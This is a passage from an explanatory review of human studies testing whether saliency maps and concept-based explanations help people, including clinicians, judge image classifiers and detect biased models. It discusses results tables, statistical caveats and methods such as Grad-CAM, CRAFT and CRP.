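Five groups of 30 to 35 people viewed each kind of image. The baseline group saw nothing more. Each of the other four groups also saw either a Grad-CAM map, an Extremal Perturbation map, a control map or three nearest examples. Extremal Perturbation searches for the 2.5% to 20% of the image that best preserves the score for the predicted class. The control map came from a separate network that marks whatever object stands out. The nearest examples were the three training images of the predicted class that ResNet-34 represented most similarly to the test image.

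The network had labeled a third of the images correctly and made ordinary mistakes on another third. The rest were adversarial images, which the researchers had altered slightly to make the network mislabel them. Someone who rejected every label would therefore have scored about 67%. In the table, accuracy covers all the images, while the acceptance rates cover only the unaltered ones.

| Condition | Objects: accuracy | Objects: correct labels accepted | Objects: wrong labels accepted | Dogs: accuracy | Dogs: correct labels accepted | Dogs: wrong labels accepted |
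|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 72.4% | 85.6% | 39.2% | 61.7% | 75.1% | 58.3% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 89.1% | 40.6% | 60.6% | 77.9% | 60.5% |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9% | 86.7% | 39.7% | 56.7% | 79.0% | 67.5% |
| Control map | 72.1% | 83.8% | 39.6% | 61.7% | 71.2% | 53.8% |
| Nearest examples | 76.1% | 89.3% | 36.7% | 57.2% | 79.6% | 67.0% |

On everyday objects, the two real saliency maps did no better than the control map, and people shown nearest examples did significantly better than people shown Grad-CAM. On dogs, no group reached the 67% accuracy that rejecting every prediction would have given. Extremal Perturbation and nearest examples both made people significantly less accurate than the baseline.

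The test contained far more mistakes than the network normally makes, so Nguyen and colleagues reweighted the results for unaltered images to match how often each kind of image occurs. For everyday objects, accuracy was then 84.8% without a map and as high as 88.8% with one. Much of this gain probably came from people accepting more correct labels, which doesn't help them catch mistakes. On images that the network had labeled correctly and with high confidence, which make up most of the collection, Grad-CAM raised acceptance from 92% to 98%.

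On dogs, a simple rule that accepted any label with at least 50% confidence, with no human involved, was right 81.1% of the time. The baseline group and all the heatmap groups did worse.

### Where maps made wrong labels more convincing

People accepted 58% of the wrong dog labels without a map and 68% with an Extremal Perturbation map. Acceptance of correct labels rose less, from 75% to 79%, so the map made people worse at telling correct labels from wrong ones. Grad-CAM had little effect on either figure, which suggests that showing a heatmap does not always make people accept more wrong labels. The control map made people slightly more likely to reject labels.

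People most often missed errors that the network made with high confidence. On dogs, they accepted 74% of these wrong labels without a map, 80% with Grad-CAM and 85% with Extremal Perturbation. Each figure is based on only about 100 answers, so the six-point difference for Grad-CAM could easily be due to chance.

The pattern is similar for altered dog images. If a third of each group's questions showed altered images, the published averages imply that people rejected about 68% of the wrong labels without an explanation, 65% with Grad-CAM, 59% with Extremal Perturbation and 58% with nearest examples. But on altered images of everyday objects, nearest examples raised accuracy by about four percentage points, to 75%.

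A likely reason for the difference is that these maps explain the predicted label, whether or not it is right. If the network mistakes a mountain dog for a Gordon setter, the map marks the parts of the dog that favored "Gordon setter". Nguyen and colleagues observed that the maps often covered a broad region of the body without picking out a distinguishing feature. To someone who doesn't know the breeds, a highlighted head suggests that the network is working properly. The nearest examples had a similar problem, because they often showed a breed almost identical to the true one. With everyday objects, people could compare the examples with the picture and see, for instance, that a bird had the wrong colors.

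Some of the answers that people accepted may have been wrongly counted as mistakes. The researchers examined the medium-difficulty everyday photographs that people shown nearest examples had misjudged, and found that about 63% had debatable official labels. This makes absolute accuracy hard to interpret, though it affects comparisons between groups less.

The researchers also tested 11 doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers in machine learning and computer vision on the everyday photographs. The five who used Grad-CAM averaged 68.0%, and the six who used nearest examples averaged 76.7%. The researchers call nearest examples significantly more useful to experts, but a standard two-sided test on the published means gives a p-value of about 0.09. No expert group worked without explanations, so the comparison can't show whether Grad-CAM helped or hurt them. Their expertise was also in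 machine learning, whereas clinicians judging a biased model's predictions bring knowledge of what is in the image.

Automated scores did not reliably predict which maps helped participants. Three common scores are based on how well a map marks the area inside a box that a person has drawn around the object. Their correlations with participants' accuracy ranged from −0.12 to 0.22.

### Predicting whether a network will find a cat

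Ahmed Alqaraawi and colleagues got a more favorable result in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* by asking participants about the network instead of the image. The 64 participants, all with a technical background, predicted whether a VGG16 network would report a cat or a horse in each of 14 new pictures. For each picture, they could study 12 similar training images and the network's results on them, half of which were correct detections and half errors.

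Half of the participants saw saliency maps for the training images. Some participants in each half saw the network's scores for its top ten labels. The maps came from Layer-wise Relevance Propagation, which passes the network's output back layer by layer to the pixels. As in the forward-simulation test on huskies, leaves and foxes, nobody saw a map of the test image.

People with maps predicted 60.7% of the outcomes correctly, compared with 55.1% for people without them (p = 0.045). The gain is less than one extra picture out of 14, and the p-value is only just below the usual threshold. The scores made no significant difference. Answering "yes, it will report the animal" every time would have been right for ten of the 14 pictures, or 71%, because the test included no pictures where the network correctly reported nothing.

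The small gain seems to have come almost entirely from cases where the network was wrong. The paper gives accuracies for each type of outcome, both for all participants and, apparently, for those with maps. These figures imply that the maps raised participants' accuracy from about 30% to 44% on animals the network missed, and from about 45% to 49% on animals it reported wrongly. Their accuracy on correct detections stayed at about 79%. Even with maps, people overestimated the network. Across all groups, they predicted that it would be right 67% of the time, but it was right on only 43% of the test pictures.

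The maps also changed what people thought the network was using. Participants listed the features they believed it was sensitive to. Alqaraawi and colleagues sorted these into features that a map could mark, such as ears or legs, and general properties, such as background or image quality. Markable features made up 84% of the list for people with maps and 55% for people without them. On horses, people with maps mentioned the background and color less often. This could put people with maps at a disadvantage if a model relies on a property of the whole image, such as contrast.

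### Guessing what the network saw instead

Shen and Huang (2020) found in *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?* that saliency maps made people worse at understanding errors. They showed online workers a picture with its correct label and told them that an algorithm had mistaken it for something else. The workers then tried to pick the algorithm's wrong label from five options. The other four were random ImageNet labels, so random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

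People in the map condition saw five maps at once: Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad and three versions of Extremal Perturbation that left 20%, 40% or 50% of the image visible. In the first experiment, 45 workers gave 1,800 answers, and accuracy was 73% with maps and 81% without. However, the two conditions used different pictures, and most of the workers took part in both. A second experiment avoided both problems by showing the same 200 pictures to separate groups of 42 and 63 workers. Accuracy was again lower with maps, at 63% compared with 73% without (p < 0.01).

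The researchers sorted the pictures by the apparent cause of the error. These are the results of the second experiment, with asterisks marking statistically significant differences.

| Apparent cause of the error | Pictures | With maps | Without maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network used only part of the object | 44 | 57% | 52% |
| It labeled another object in the picture | 20 | 74% | 71% |
| It confused two classes that look alike | 112 | 66% | 84%* |
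| It relied on the background or setting | 18 | 41% | 59%* |
| The official label was wrong | 6 | 67% | 77% |

The background errors matter most for bias detection. In one example, the network labeled a bathroom "shower curtain" although the picture contained no curtain, presumably because the two often appear together in the training images. A map that highlights the bathroom should in principle expose this spurious cue, yet maps lowered participants' accuracy on such pictures in both experiments. This result is tentative because there were few such pictures and the researchers inferred the causes of the errors by looking at the images.

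People without maps could do well by choosing the option that best matched the whole scene. With four random alternatives, "shower curtain" is an easy guess for a bathroom. The maps may have drawn people's attention to fragments of the picture instead. Shen and Huang suggest other possibilities, including that attribution methods may work poorly on the images that a classifier gets wrong. Because everyone in the map condition saw all five maps together, the experiments can't show whether a single map would have done less harm.

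### What people had to infer

When people predicted whether a network would report a cat, the maps showed them which parts of earlier images had counted as evidence, which they could not learn from the pictures and results alone. They could then look for the same parts in a new picture. When people judged whether a label was true, the map could not replace their own knowledge, which they had for household objects but mostly lacked for dog breeds. The workers who had to guess a network's incorrect label knew the correct one, but a bright patch on a domed roof doesn't show whether the network classified it as a carousel or a rickshaw.

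Across user studies, Müller found that saliency maps usually helped with tasks about the model only when its prediction was wrong, and with tasks about the image only when the prediction was correct. The cat-and-horse predictions fit this pattern, as does the higher acceptance of correct labels in the study by Nguyen and colleagues. The guessing experiments don't fit it, because people were reasoning about a model's errors and the maps made them less accurate.

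### Later tests and newer models

All three studies date from 2020 and 2021 and used networks that are now old. ResNet-34 classified about 73% of ImageNet photographs correctly. A better classifier makes fewer mistakes and probably different ones, so these accuracies are now of historical interest. But people will still find it hard to judge an unfamiliar dog breed, even when the network is better.

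Over-acceptance also occurred in other experiments. *HIVE* (2021) tested four kinds of explanation, including Grad-CAM, with nearly 1,000 participants. The explanations increased trust even in incorrect predictions, and people could not use them to tell correct predictions from incorrect ones. *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy* (Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen, 2022) repeated the accept-or-reject task on bird species with ResNet-50, a larger network of the same family. People without an explanation accepted 59% of the wrong labels, and people shown nearest examples accepted 67%. Both figures are within a percentage point of those for dogs, although the groups in the bird study judged different sets of images.

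Studies of newer kinds of model have also used different tasks. CLIP, a 2021 model, scores how well a caption fits an image. In *Grad-ECLIP* (2025), 34 people predicted which of two captions CLIP would score higher. They were right 67.6% of the time without maps and 80.0% with them. But everyone answered the questions without maps first, so practice may explain part of the gain. The maps were also of the test images themselves, so they could have revealed the answers. The reported p-value of 0.032 is one-sided, and the usual two-sided test gives about 0.07.

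Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, had people study example images and heatmaps to learn what individual features in six vision models respond to. People scored 86 at locating the features of a conventionally trained model and between 71 and 80 for those of four widely used general-purpose models, where chance is 50. They were most confident when describing the features of DINOv2, the model whose features they located least accurately. No one had to spot an error in this experiment, but the results give little reason to expect newer models to be easier to check by eye.

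## Clinicians working with biased models

Most of the laypeople who judged dog breeds had no way to tell whether a highlighted patch of fur was a good reason for a label. Clinicians looking at a chest X-ray are better prepared, because they know that pneumonia shows in the lungs and not in the collarbones. Regulators have counted on this knowledge. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, US Food and Drug Administration guidance asks developers to make a model's logic as transparent as possible so that clinicians can review it. Sarah Jabbour, a doctoral student in computer science at the university, and her colleagues published a randomized test of this idea in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* in 2023.

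### Predicting pneumonia from age

In the study, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states worked through nine short case descriptions (vignettes) of patients hospitalized with acute respiratory failure. Each vignette gave the patient's symptoms, physical examination, laboratory results and chest X-ray. The clinicians judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) had caused the respiratory failure. Their accuracy was the number of correct diagnoses divided by the total assessments.

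Two vignettes had no model and served as the baseline. Six included a model's predictions, three of them standard and three biased. The remaining vignette had a consultation with a colleague instead of a model, according to The Hospitalist. The researchers randomly assigned 231 clinicians to see the predictions alone and 226 to see them with heatmaps over the X-rays.

The researchers deliberately built biased models, one of which gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or older. To make this model, they trained a network to predict age from the X-ray and presented its output to the clinicians as a prediction of pneumonia. Its heatmaps therefore marked signs of age, such as low bone density. In one example published by the University of Michigan, the heatmap highlights the collarbones, chest bones and vertebrae of a patient without pneumonia. The standard model's heatmap for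 a patient with pneumonia highlights part of the left lung.

Age is a less clearly spurious cue than snow behind a wolf. Pneumonia is more common in old people, so a good clinician takes age into account. The model's fault was that age determined its diagnosis. Unlike the hospital tags that Adebayo and colleagues pasted onto hand X-rays, age also doesn't appear as a separate mark in the image. A viewer who sees bones highlighted has to infer, without help from the map, that the model is using bone density and therefore age.

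AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that 66.7% of the clinicians did not know that a model could be systematically biased by patient demographics. Only 31.6% had used decision-support tools before.

### Results with and without heatmaps

The clinicians' baseline accuracy was 73.0%. The table shows how it changed when they saw a model's predictions, with 95% confidence intervals.

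| Predictions shown | Change from baseline | Confidence interval | Resulting accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points | 0.5 to 5.2 | 75.9% |
| Standard, with heatmaps | +4.4 points | 2.0 to 6.9 | 77.4% |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −15.5 to −7.2 | 61.7% |
| Biased, with heatmaps | −9.1 points | −13.2 to −4.9 | 63.9% |

If each clinician made three assessments per vignette, they made nine on the three biased vignettes. A loss of 11.3 points in accuracy is then about one extra wrong assessment per clinician. The heatmaps reduced the loss by 2.3 points (the published figures are rounded), or about one fewer wrong assessment for every five clinicians.

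The confidence interval for that reduction runs from −2.7 to 7.2 points. Because it includes zero, the experiment doesn't establish that heatmaps helped. Even if they had no effect, more than a third of such experiments would show a difference at least this large in either direction.

The interval also doesn't rule out a useful benefit. A clinician who recognized and ignored every biased prediction would have performed at about the baseline level, so the heatmaps could have recovered roughly 11 points at most. The best estimate is that they recovered a fifth of this, but the interval ranges from making the harm about a quarter worse to removing nearly two thirds of it. Its width implies that the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a benefit only if the true benefit was at least about 7 points. A heatmap that prevented a third of the harm would be worth having in a hospital, but this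 study would probably have missed that benefit.

There is stronger evidence that the biased model did harm even when clinicians saw heatmaps. The loss in that condition was 4.9 points at the favorable end of its interval. Even if the heatmaps helped a little, a hospital would have been wrong to rely on them to protect its patients from this model.

Clinicians shown heatmaps were also slightly more accurate on the standard predictions, by 1.5 points. Less than one point of the 2.3-point gain on biased predictions is therefore specific to bias. If clinicians had mainly used the maps to catch the biased model, the gap between the two gains should have been larger. The similar gains could mean that the maps made clinicians look at the X-rays more carefully, or that the group with maps happened to contain slightly better diagnosticians. The study had no control map, which would have helped to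 distinguish these possibilities.

### From the heatmap to the diagnosis

The age-based model's heatmap could help only if a clinician noticed it, saw that the marked region was irrelevant to pneumonia, inferred that the prediction was unreliable, and gave the prediction less weight. Failure at any of these steps could lead to the same wrong diagnosis.

Some clinicians may hardly have looked at the map, since they also had a case history, laboratory results and the model's prediction to consider. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) recorded where 19 intensive-care physicians looked while they chose drug doses for a mannequin in a simulated hospital room. A screen showed a dose recommendation, which was sometimes unsafe, and four kinds of explanation. The screen drew an average of 962 fixations (moments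 when the gaze rests on one spot) when the recommendation was unsafe and 704 when it was safe (p = 0.002). Almost all of the additional fixations were on the recommendation itself. The explanations drew an average of 94 fixations in unsafe cases and 75 in safe ones, but the sample was too small to confirm this difference.

None of those explanations was a saliency map, and choosing a dose differs from reading an X-ray. But the physicians apparently noticed something wrong with the unsafe doses without consulting the explanations. A wrong prediction of pneumonia is harder to notice, because pneumonia is a plausible diagnosis in a patient who has trouble breathing.

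The marked region may not have looked obviously irrelevant to clinicians who did study the map. In a chest X-ray, the ribs and collarbones partly overlap the lungs, so a highlight on a rib can look like a highlight on the lung behind it. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) describes a related risk of confirmation bias. A doctor who finds a genuine sign of disease in a highlighted area will tend to assume that the model used this sign, although the map doesn't show whether it did. The area might also contain a ruler or a surgical pen mark, both known spurious cues in photographs of skin.

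Even a clinician who saw that the model had marked bone could have drawn the wrong conclusion. Someone who had never heard of demographic bias might have taken the highlight for a display error, or assumed the model had found a subtle sign that doctors miss. Jabbour stressed after the study that clinicians need to understand what an explanation is communicating.

Finally, clinicians who distrusted the model may still have leaned toward pneumonia after reading that it was very likely, especially if they were already considering that diagnosis. Those who disregarded the prediction still had to diagnose a difficult patient, and clinicians working without a model were right only 73% of the time.

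The study can't show which of these steps failed. The clinicians gave diagnoses and, according to Michigan Medicine's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, treatment recommendations based on them, but neither shows how they used the map. Nobody asked them to detect a bias, say what the model relied on or decide whether it was fit for use. Some may have recognized that the highlighted bones were a bad sign and still diagnosed pneumonia, and others may have reached the correct diagnosis from the laboratory results without looking at the map. The data support only the statement that the explanations did not demonstrably help clinicians diagnose patients when the model was biased, not the broader claim, relayed in Miliard's news report *JAMA research*, that the explanations did not help them recognize biased models.

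Still, the results narrow the possible explanations somewhat. The clinicians did not ignore the model, since its biased predictions changed many of their answers. Lack of medical knowledge was probably not the cause either, at least for pneumonia, because everyone in the study knew which organ it affects. The clinicians probably either did not attend to the map or did not work out what it implied about the prediction. Asking them after each case what they thought the model had used would have helped distinguish these two explanations.

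### How often clinical studies test for wrong predictions

Few other studies with clinicians have examined the problem. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of imaging models, and 37 of those studies used attribution methods. The median study had ten evaluators. The largest had 118, who were not medical experts.

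The review does not include the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, which had more than half as many participants as all 51 studies together. Its statement that the field lacks randomized controlled trials therefore needs qualifying. But its picture of what researchers usually measure is informative:

| Outcome | Studies that measured it explicitly | Positive results | Negative results |
|---|---|---|---|
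| Understanding | 33 | 25 | 2 |
| Trust | 33 | 24 | 1 |
| Diagnostic decisions | 34 | 23 | 1 |
| Safety | 6 | 2 | 2 |

Explanations did well on the outcomes that researchers measured often, but they had no consistent effect on safety, meaning whether they make clinicians less likely to accept a wrong prediction. A hospital needs explanations to have this effect if its model is biased. Two studies were positive, two were negative, and the rest had mixed or null results. In one of the negative studies, ten clinicians followed the model 86% of the time even on cases where researchers had deliberately made it wrong. Both positive studies changed how clinicians received advice, for example by presenting arguments for and against a diagnosis, instead of adding a heatmap to a prediction.

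Ud Din and colleagues also discuss a larger experiment, which they excluded from their main analysis because its explanations were designed by hand. In it, 92 radiologists made 2,760 decisions about mammograms. Heatmaps did not make them less reliant on incorrect suggestions, with or without numerical descriptions. This agrees with the results of Jabbour and colleagues. Because the heatmaps were made by hand, it also suggests that poor attribution methods are not the only reason heatmaps fail.

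However, the review does not describe any of the six safety studies as planting a bias. One of its 51 studies did concern bias directly. It was about MEDebiaser, a tool that lets doctors correct an image classifier, but the review does not count it as a test of safety.

A model's advice may also have less influence in ordinary practice than in a survey. In one of the reviewed studies, 45 emergency physicians received predictions and Grad-CAM maps while treating real patients with suspected COVID-19, and they did not change their diagnoses. Neither a biased model nor a good one would have much effect in a department where nobody acts on its output.

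### Neurosurgeons grading brain tumors

In *Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence Assistance and its Explanation* (2024), Jin, Fatehi and colleagues asked 35 neurosurgeons, most of them still in training, to grade brain tumors from 25 MRI scans. For each scan, the neurosurgeons first gave their own answer. They could revise it after seeing the model's prediction, and again after seeing a SmoothGrad heatmap. The researchers had chosen SmoothGrad from 16 attribution methods because it scored best for faithfulness to this model.

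The neurosurgeons' average accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the model's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and the saliency map. Adding the prediction improved accuracy significantly (p = 0.002), but adding the map made no significant difference (p = 0.35). The model itself was right on 88% of the scans, so the neurosurgeons who saw its predictions were about as accurate as the model.

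Ud Din and colleagues report that 31% of the changes neurosurgeons made to their grades after seeing the saliency maps were incorrect. There were only two possible grades, so every change either corrected a mistake or introduced one. The net gain of 0.8 points therefore implies that the maps changed only about 2% of the grades. Most neurosurgeons had already decided whether to agree with the model before they saw a map.

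The clinicians also rated how well each map agreed with their own clinical judgment, on a scale from 0 to 10. In two examples that the researchers chose for illustration, the map for a correct prediction scored only 3.1 and the map for an incorrect prediction scored 6.7, although the researchers have doubts about the official label of the second scan. A clinician who trusted the model whenever its map looked sensible would have misjudged both predictions. Jin and colleagues attribute the maps' failure to their lack of explicit reasons or descriptions of clinical features that could help doctors recognize a wrong prediction.

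This study did not test a biased model. The network made ordinary mistakes on only three of the 25 scans, so each neurosurgeon had few chances to catch one.

### Dermatologists and named features

Explanations that name clinical features did somewhat better in a study of skin cancer. Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, trained a network on features that dermatologists had annotated. The network could then name a feature typical of a melanoma or a harmless mole and outline where it appeared. Seventy-six dermatologists each diagnosed 16 magnified images, half of them melanomas. They saw the network's diagnosis alone in one phase and the diagnosis with its explanation in another.

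The 76 dermatologists' balanced accuracy, the average of the share of melanomas and the share of moles they identified correctly, rose from 79.9% to 82.7% (p = 0.013). The gain is less than half an image per person. Thirty-four dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

The doctors always saw the images without explanations first, then saw the same images in the same order with explanations at least two weeks later. Chanda and colleagues argue that memory is less likely to explain the gain because doctors remember medical images poorly. But a difference in attention between the two sessions could have contributed, and the study had no group that saw the images twice without explanations.

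The network in this study had no planted bias either. Its balanced accuracy was 86.5% on the collection from which the images came, so the dermatologists could improve by agreeing with it more often. In the 753 readings for which the paper reports agreement, they agreed with the network 644 times without explanations and 658 times with them, an increase of 1.9 percentage points. If the same rates held for everyone, about five sixths of the gain in accuracy came from accepting more of the network's correct diagnoses and a sixth from rejecting more of its wrong ones. With a biased model, the same increase in agreement could lower accuracy for the patients whom the bias affects.

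## Whether other explanations do better on the same tests

If saliency maps fail because they show which parts of an image a model uses but not what it detects there, explanations that show what it detects should help people more. TCAV offers limited support for this, since informed participants clearly rejected the biased dog classifier only when they used TCAV. But TCAV works only if someone has chosen the right concept to test. Newer methods extract concepts from the network automatically, and researchers have tried two of them on the same husky, leaf and fox tests as the maps.

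### CRAFT on huskies, leaves and foxes

Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, start from the images that a model assigns to one class, including those it gets wrong. They cut random crops from these images and run each crop through the first part of the network, which turns it into a list of non-negative numbers called activations. The lists for all the crops form a table $A$, which CRAFT approximates as the product of two much smaller tables:

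$$\min_{U \ge 0,\; W \ge 0} \tfrac{1}{2} \left\| A - U W^{\top} \right\|_F^2$$

The expression is half the sum of squared errors in the approximation. Each column of $W$ is a concept, meaning a pattern of activations that recurs across crops, and each row of $U$ gives the amount of each concept in one crop. For example, if "snow" is the pattern (2, 0, 1) and "fur" is (0, 1, 0), a crop with activations (4, 1, 2) contains two units of snow and one of fur. The amounts can't be negative, so concepts never cancel out, which tends to produce patterns that people find meaningful.

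CRAFT shows the image crops that contain the most of each concept but doesn't name the concept, so the viewer has to notice what the crops have in common, such as snow.

A concept that people recognize may still be unimportant to the model. To measure importance, CRAFT multiplies the concept amounts by random factors $M_1, \dots, M_r$ between 0 and 1, feeds the result through the rest of the network, and records the output $Y$. The importance of concept $i$ is its total Sobol index:

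$$S_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{M_{\sim i}}\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid M_{\sim i})\big]}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}$$

Here $M_{\sim i}$ stands for all the factors except $M_i$. The numerator is the average variation that remains when only concept $i$ changes, so a concept the model ignores scores zero.

CRAFT can also draw a separate saliency map for each concept. In one example, a network labeled a photograph of an astronaut on the moon as a "shovel". CRAFT traced the error to two concepts that the researchers identified as dirt and ski pants, which people often wear when they shovel snow.

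Fel and colleagues ran the human test with Colin and colleagues' forward-simulation protocol. One new group saw CRAFT's concepts with their maps, another saw the concepts alone, and a third used ACE, an older method that groups similar image segments into concepts. The table gives average accuracy over the three rounds, with utility scores (accuracy relative to the baseline) in parentheses.

| Condition | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
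|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
| Best attribution method for the task | 82.5% (1.34) | 85.0% (1.13) | 60.0% (1.00) |
| ACE | 71.0% (1.15) | 78.6% (1.05) | 47.0% (0.78) |
| CRAFT, concepts only | 84.8% (1.38) | 84.6% (1.12) | 52.8% (0.88) |
| CRAFT, concepts and maps | 94.5% (1.53) | 86.1% (1.15) | 52.2% (0.87) |

In the husky test, where the bias was a snowy background, people who used the full version of CRAFT got about 20 of the 21 answers right, three more than people who used Grad-CAM. The full version shows both what the model detected and where in the image, while Grad-CAM shows only where. People who saw only CRAFT's concepts did about as well as people who used Grad-CAM.

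On leaves, CRAFT beat the best attribution method by about one percentage point, or a quarter of one test question, which is far too little to show that concepts added anything.

On foxes, all three concept groups did worse than people with no explanation. Their 79 members averaged about 50%, the same as guessing. If their scores varied as much as those in the original experiment, the gap of almost ten points from the baseline is unlikely to be due to chance. The concepts may have distracted people from any small clues the baseline group had found. However, the paper reuses the baseline and saliency-map scores from the earlier study and lists new participants only for the concept groups, so the groups may also have differed in other ways. The husky comparison has the same weakness, but a lead of 33 points over the baseline is too large to dismiss for that reason.

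The fox result counts against the argument that saliency maps failed there because they didn't show what the model detected in the highlighted regions. Fel and colleagues added that information with CRAFT, and accuracy did not improve. The fox errors may follow no learnable rule, or crops of fox ears may be as hard to tell apart as highlighted ears. In the second case, CRAFT only gave viewers more pictures to compare. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that some concepts are hard to name and may encourage confirmation bias, and they suggest adding written descriptions.

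### Known biases and a grid of sorted images

Snow is easy to isolate in a crop, but Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, tested cues that overlap. They generated images of two imaginary animals made of blocks, Peeky and Stretchy, which differ in whether one pair of legs points inward or outward. They could also vary the animal's color, posture and block shape, and the background color.

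The researchers made color a spurious cue. When the position of the legs was ambiguous, Stretchies were more often red and Peekies more often blue. The researchers also linked block shape to the type of animal, but only in images where the legs were enough to identify it. Posture and background were unrelated to the type of animal.

The researchers controlled the images, so they could change one attribute at a time and see what the trained network relied on. Changing the legs reversed 41.7% of its predictions, compared with 7.1% for color, 3.9% for block shape and 2.6% for the background. Changes to color and shape also tended to shift the output in a consistent direction, while background changes shifted it either way at random. The correct answer was therefore that legs, color and shape were relevant and that posture and background were not.

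The 240 online participants each saw one of three displays and marked the five attributes as relevant or irrelevant. The baseline display was a grid of 50 images in five columns, sorted by the model's output from "very certain" Peeky through "unsure" to "very certain" Stretchy. The second display showed concepts found automatically by a factorization similar to CRAFT's, with the matching regions highlighted.

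The third display used counterfactual explanations, which are changed versions of the input that show what would alter the model's output. To make them, the researchers used an invertible network, whose internal representation $\varphi(x)$ contains enough information to reconstruct the image exactly. The classifier's score is a weighted sum of this representation with weights $w$, so moving the representation along $w$ changes the score by a known amount:

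$$\tilde{x} = \varphi^{-1}\big(\varphi(x) + \alpha w\big), \qquad \text{change in score} = \alpha\, w^{\top} w$$

Participants saw rows of images in which an animal gradually changed from one the model considered a Peeky to one it considered a Stretchy.

After excluding people whose written answers showed that they had seriously misunderstood the task, the researchers had 192 participants. This is how many of them judged each attribute correctly:

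| Attribute | Relevant to the model | Sorted images | Counterfactuals | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leg position | Yes | 85.9% | 100.0% | 45.8% |
| Animal color | Yes | 59.2% | 82.3% | 32.2% |
| Block shape | Yes | 93.0% | 90.3% | 32.2% |
| Background | No | 95.8% | 79.0% | 18.6% |
| Posture | No | 70.4% | 71.0% | 32.2% |
| Average | | 80.8% | 84.5% | 32.2% |

The concept group did far worse than the baseline (p < 0.001). Someone who marked every attribute as relevant would have scored 60%, nearly twice the group's score. Participants often expected a relevant feature to be highlighted by itself in every image, but the highlight usually covered at least the whole animal. Some people pointed out that this could mean color, shape or rotation, so the concepts had the same drawback as a saliency map. The concepts also correlated only weakly with the model's output (0.21 to 0.34), so better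 ones might have helped more.

Counterfactuals were not significantly better than the sorted images overall (p = 0.44). They helped people recognize that the legs (p < 0.001) and color (p = 0.033) mattered, but also led more people to conclude wrongly that the background did (p = 0.033). The background did change in the counterfactual images, but only about a tenth as much as the animal's color. Of the 21 people who reported seeing this change, 12 concluded that the background mattered. They had read the images correctly but had no way to tell how large a change had to be to matter.

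The sorted grid was a demanding comparison because it showed people 50 images at once and how certain the model was about each, whereas the baseline group in the husky task saw 15 images with only the predicted labels. A viewer can scan the grid's columns for any attribute, including color and posture, which a highlighted region can't isolate. The grid also requires no access to the network's internals. An explanation that can't outperform the grid is hard to justify, even if it would outperform a few unsorted examples.

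But a sorted grid shows only which attributes correlate with the output, not which ones cause it. Clear Peekies usually had cubic blocks, so block shape would have correlated with the model's answers even if the network had ignored it. The 93% accuracy for shape may overstate what people learned about the model. With real photographs, where many features occur together, the same reasoning could lead people to report biases the model doesn't have. Changing one feature at a time avoids this problem.

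Participants using the grid could also have done better at detecting the color bias, the less visible of the two cues. Many participants expected every image to fit a rule, and most of them missed the color bias because some Peekies were red.

The study had no saliency-map group, so it can't show whether concepts or counterfactuals are better than maps. It also measured whether people recognized a bias, not whether they objected to it. In pilot studies, Sixt and colleagues found that people considered a model fit for deployment even when they knew it was biased.

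### Recognizing when a model ignores an artifact

Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, compared a concept-based explanation directly with saliency maps. Their method, CRP, builds on Layer-wise Relevance Propagation, the method behind the maps in the cat-and-horse experiment. If unit $i$ contributes $z_{ij}$ to the total input $z_j$ of unit $j$, it receives the same share of that unit's relevance (its credit for the output):

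$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j} R_j$$

CRP makes a map for one channel by blocking this flow through every other channel in a chosen layer. A channel is a set of units that respond to the same pattern across the image. CRP then shows other images in which that channel contributed most to a prediction, so that viewers can infer the pattern.

In the human experiment, the researchers trained one classifier that used a thick black border as a spurious cue and one that did not. Online workers saw explanations for images with the border and judged whether it had affected each prediction. Each group of 25 workers saw explanations from either CRP or one of four attribution methods. Guessing would give 50% in both columns.

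| Explanation | Correct when the model used the border | Correct when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| CRP | 89.1% | 72.6% |
| Grad-CAM | 74.9% | 52.6% |
| Integrated Gradients | 53.7% | 49.7% |

People were significantly more accurate with CRP than with any of the four attribution methods. With Grad-CAM, the second-best method, people raised a false alarm about 47% of the time when the model ignored the border. CRP reduced this to 27%, a large improvement but still a high rate for an auditor. If one prediction in ten depended on the border, about three quarters of CRP users' alarms would be false.

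The advantage is less certain for several reasons. Participants knew that the border might be the problem, so the results don't show whether CRP would help an auditor who hadn't been told to suspect it. The study reports no group that worked without explanations and no group that saw sorted images. The published margins of error also match a calculation that treats the roughly 175 answers in each group as independent, although they came from only 25 people. Correcting for that would widen the margins.

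Participants' impressions were again a poor indicator of how well an explanation worked. Integrated Gradients users did barely better than chance but reported the most confidence, at about 77%, compared with 76% for CRP users. Participants rated CRP the least clear, probably because it gave them more to study.

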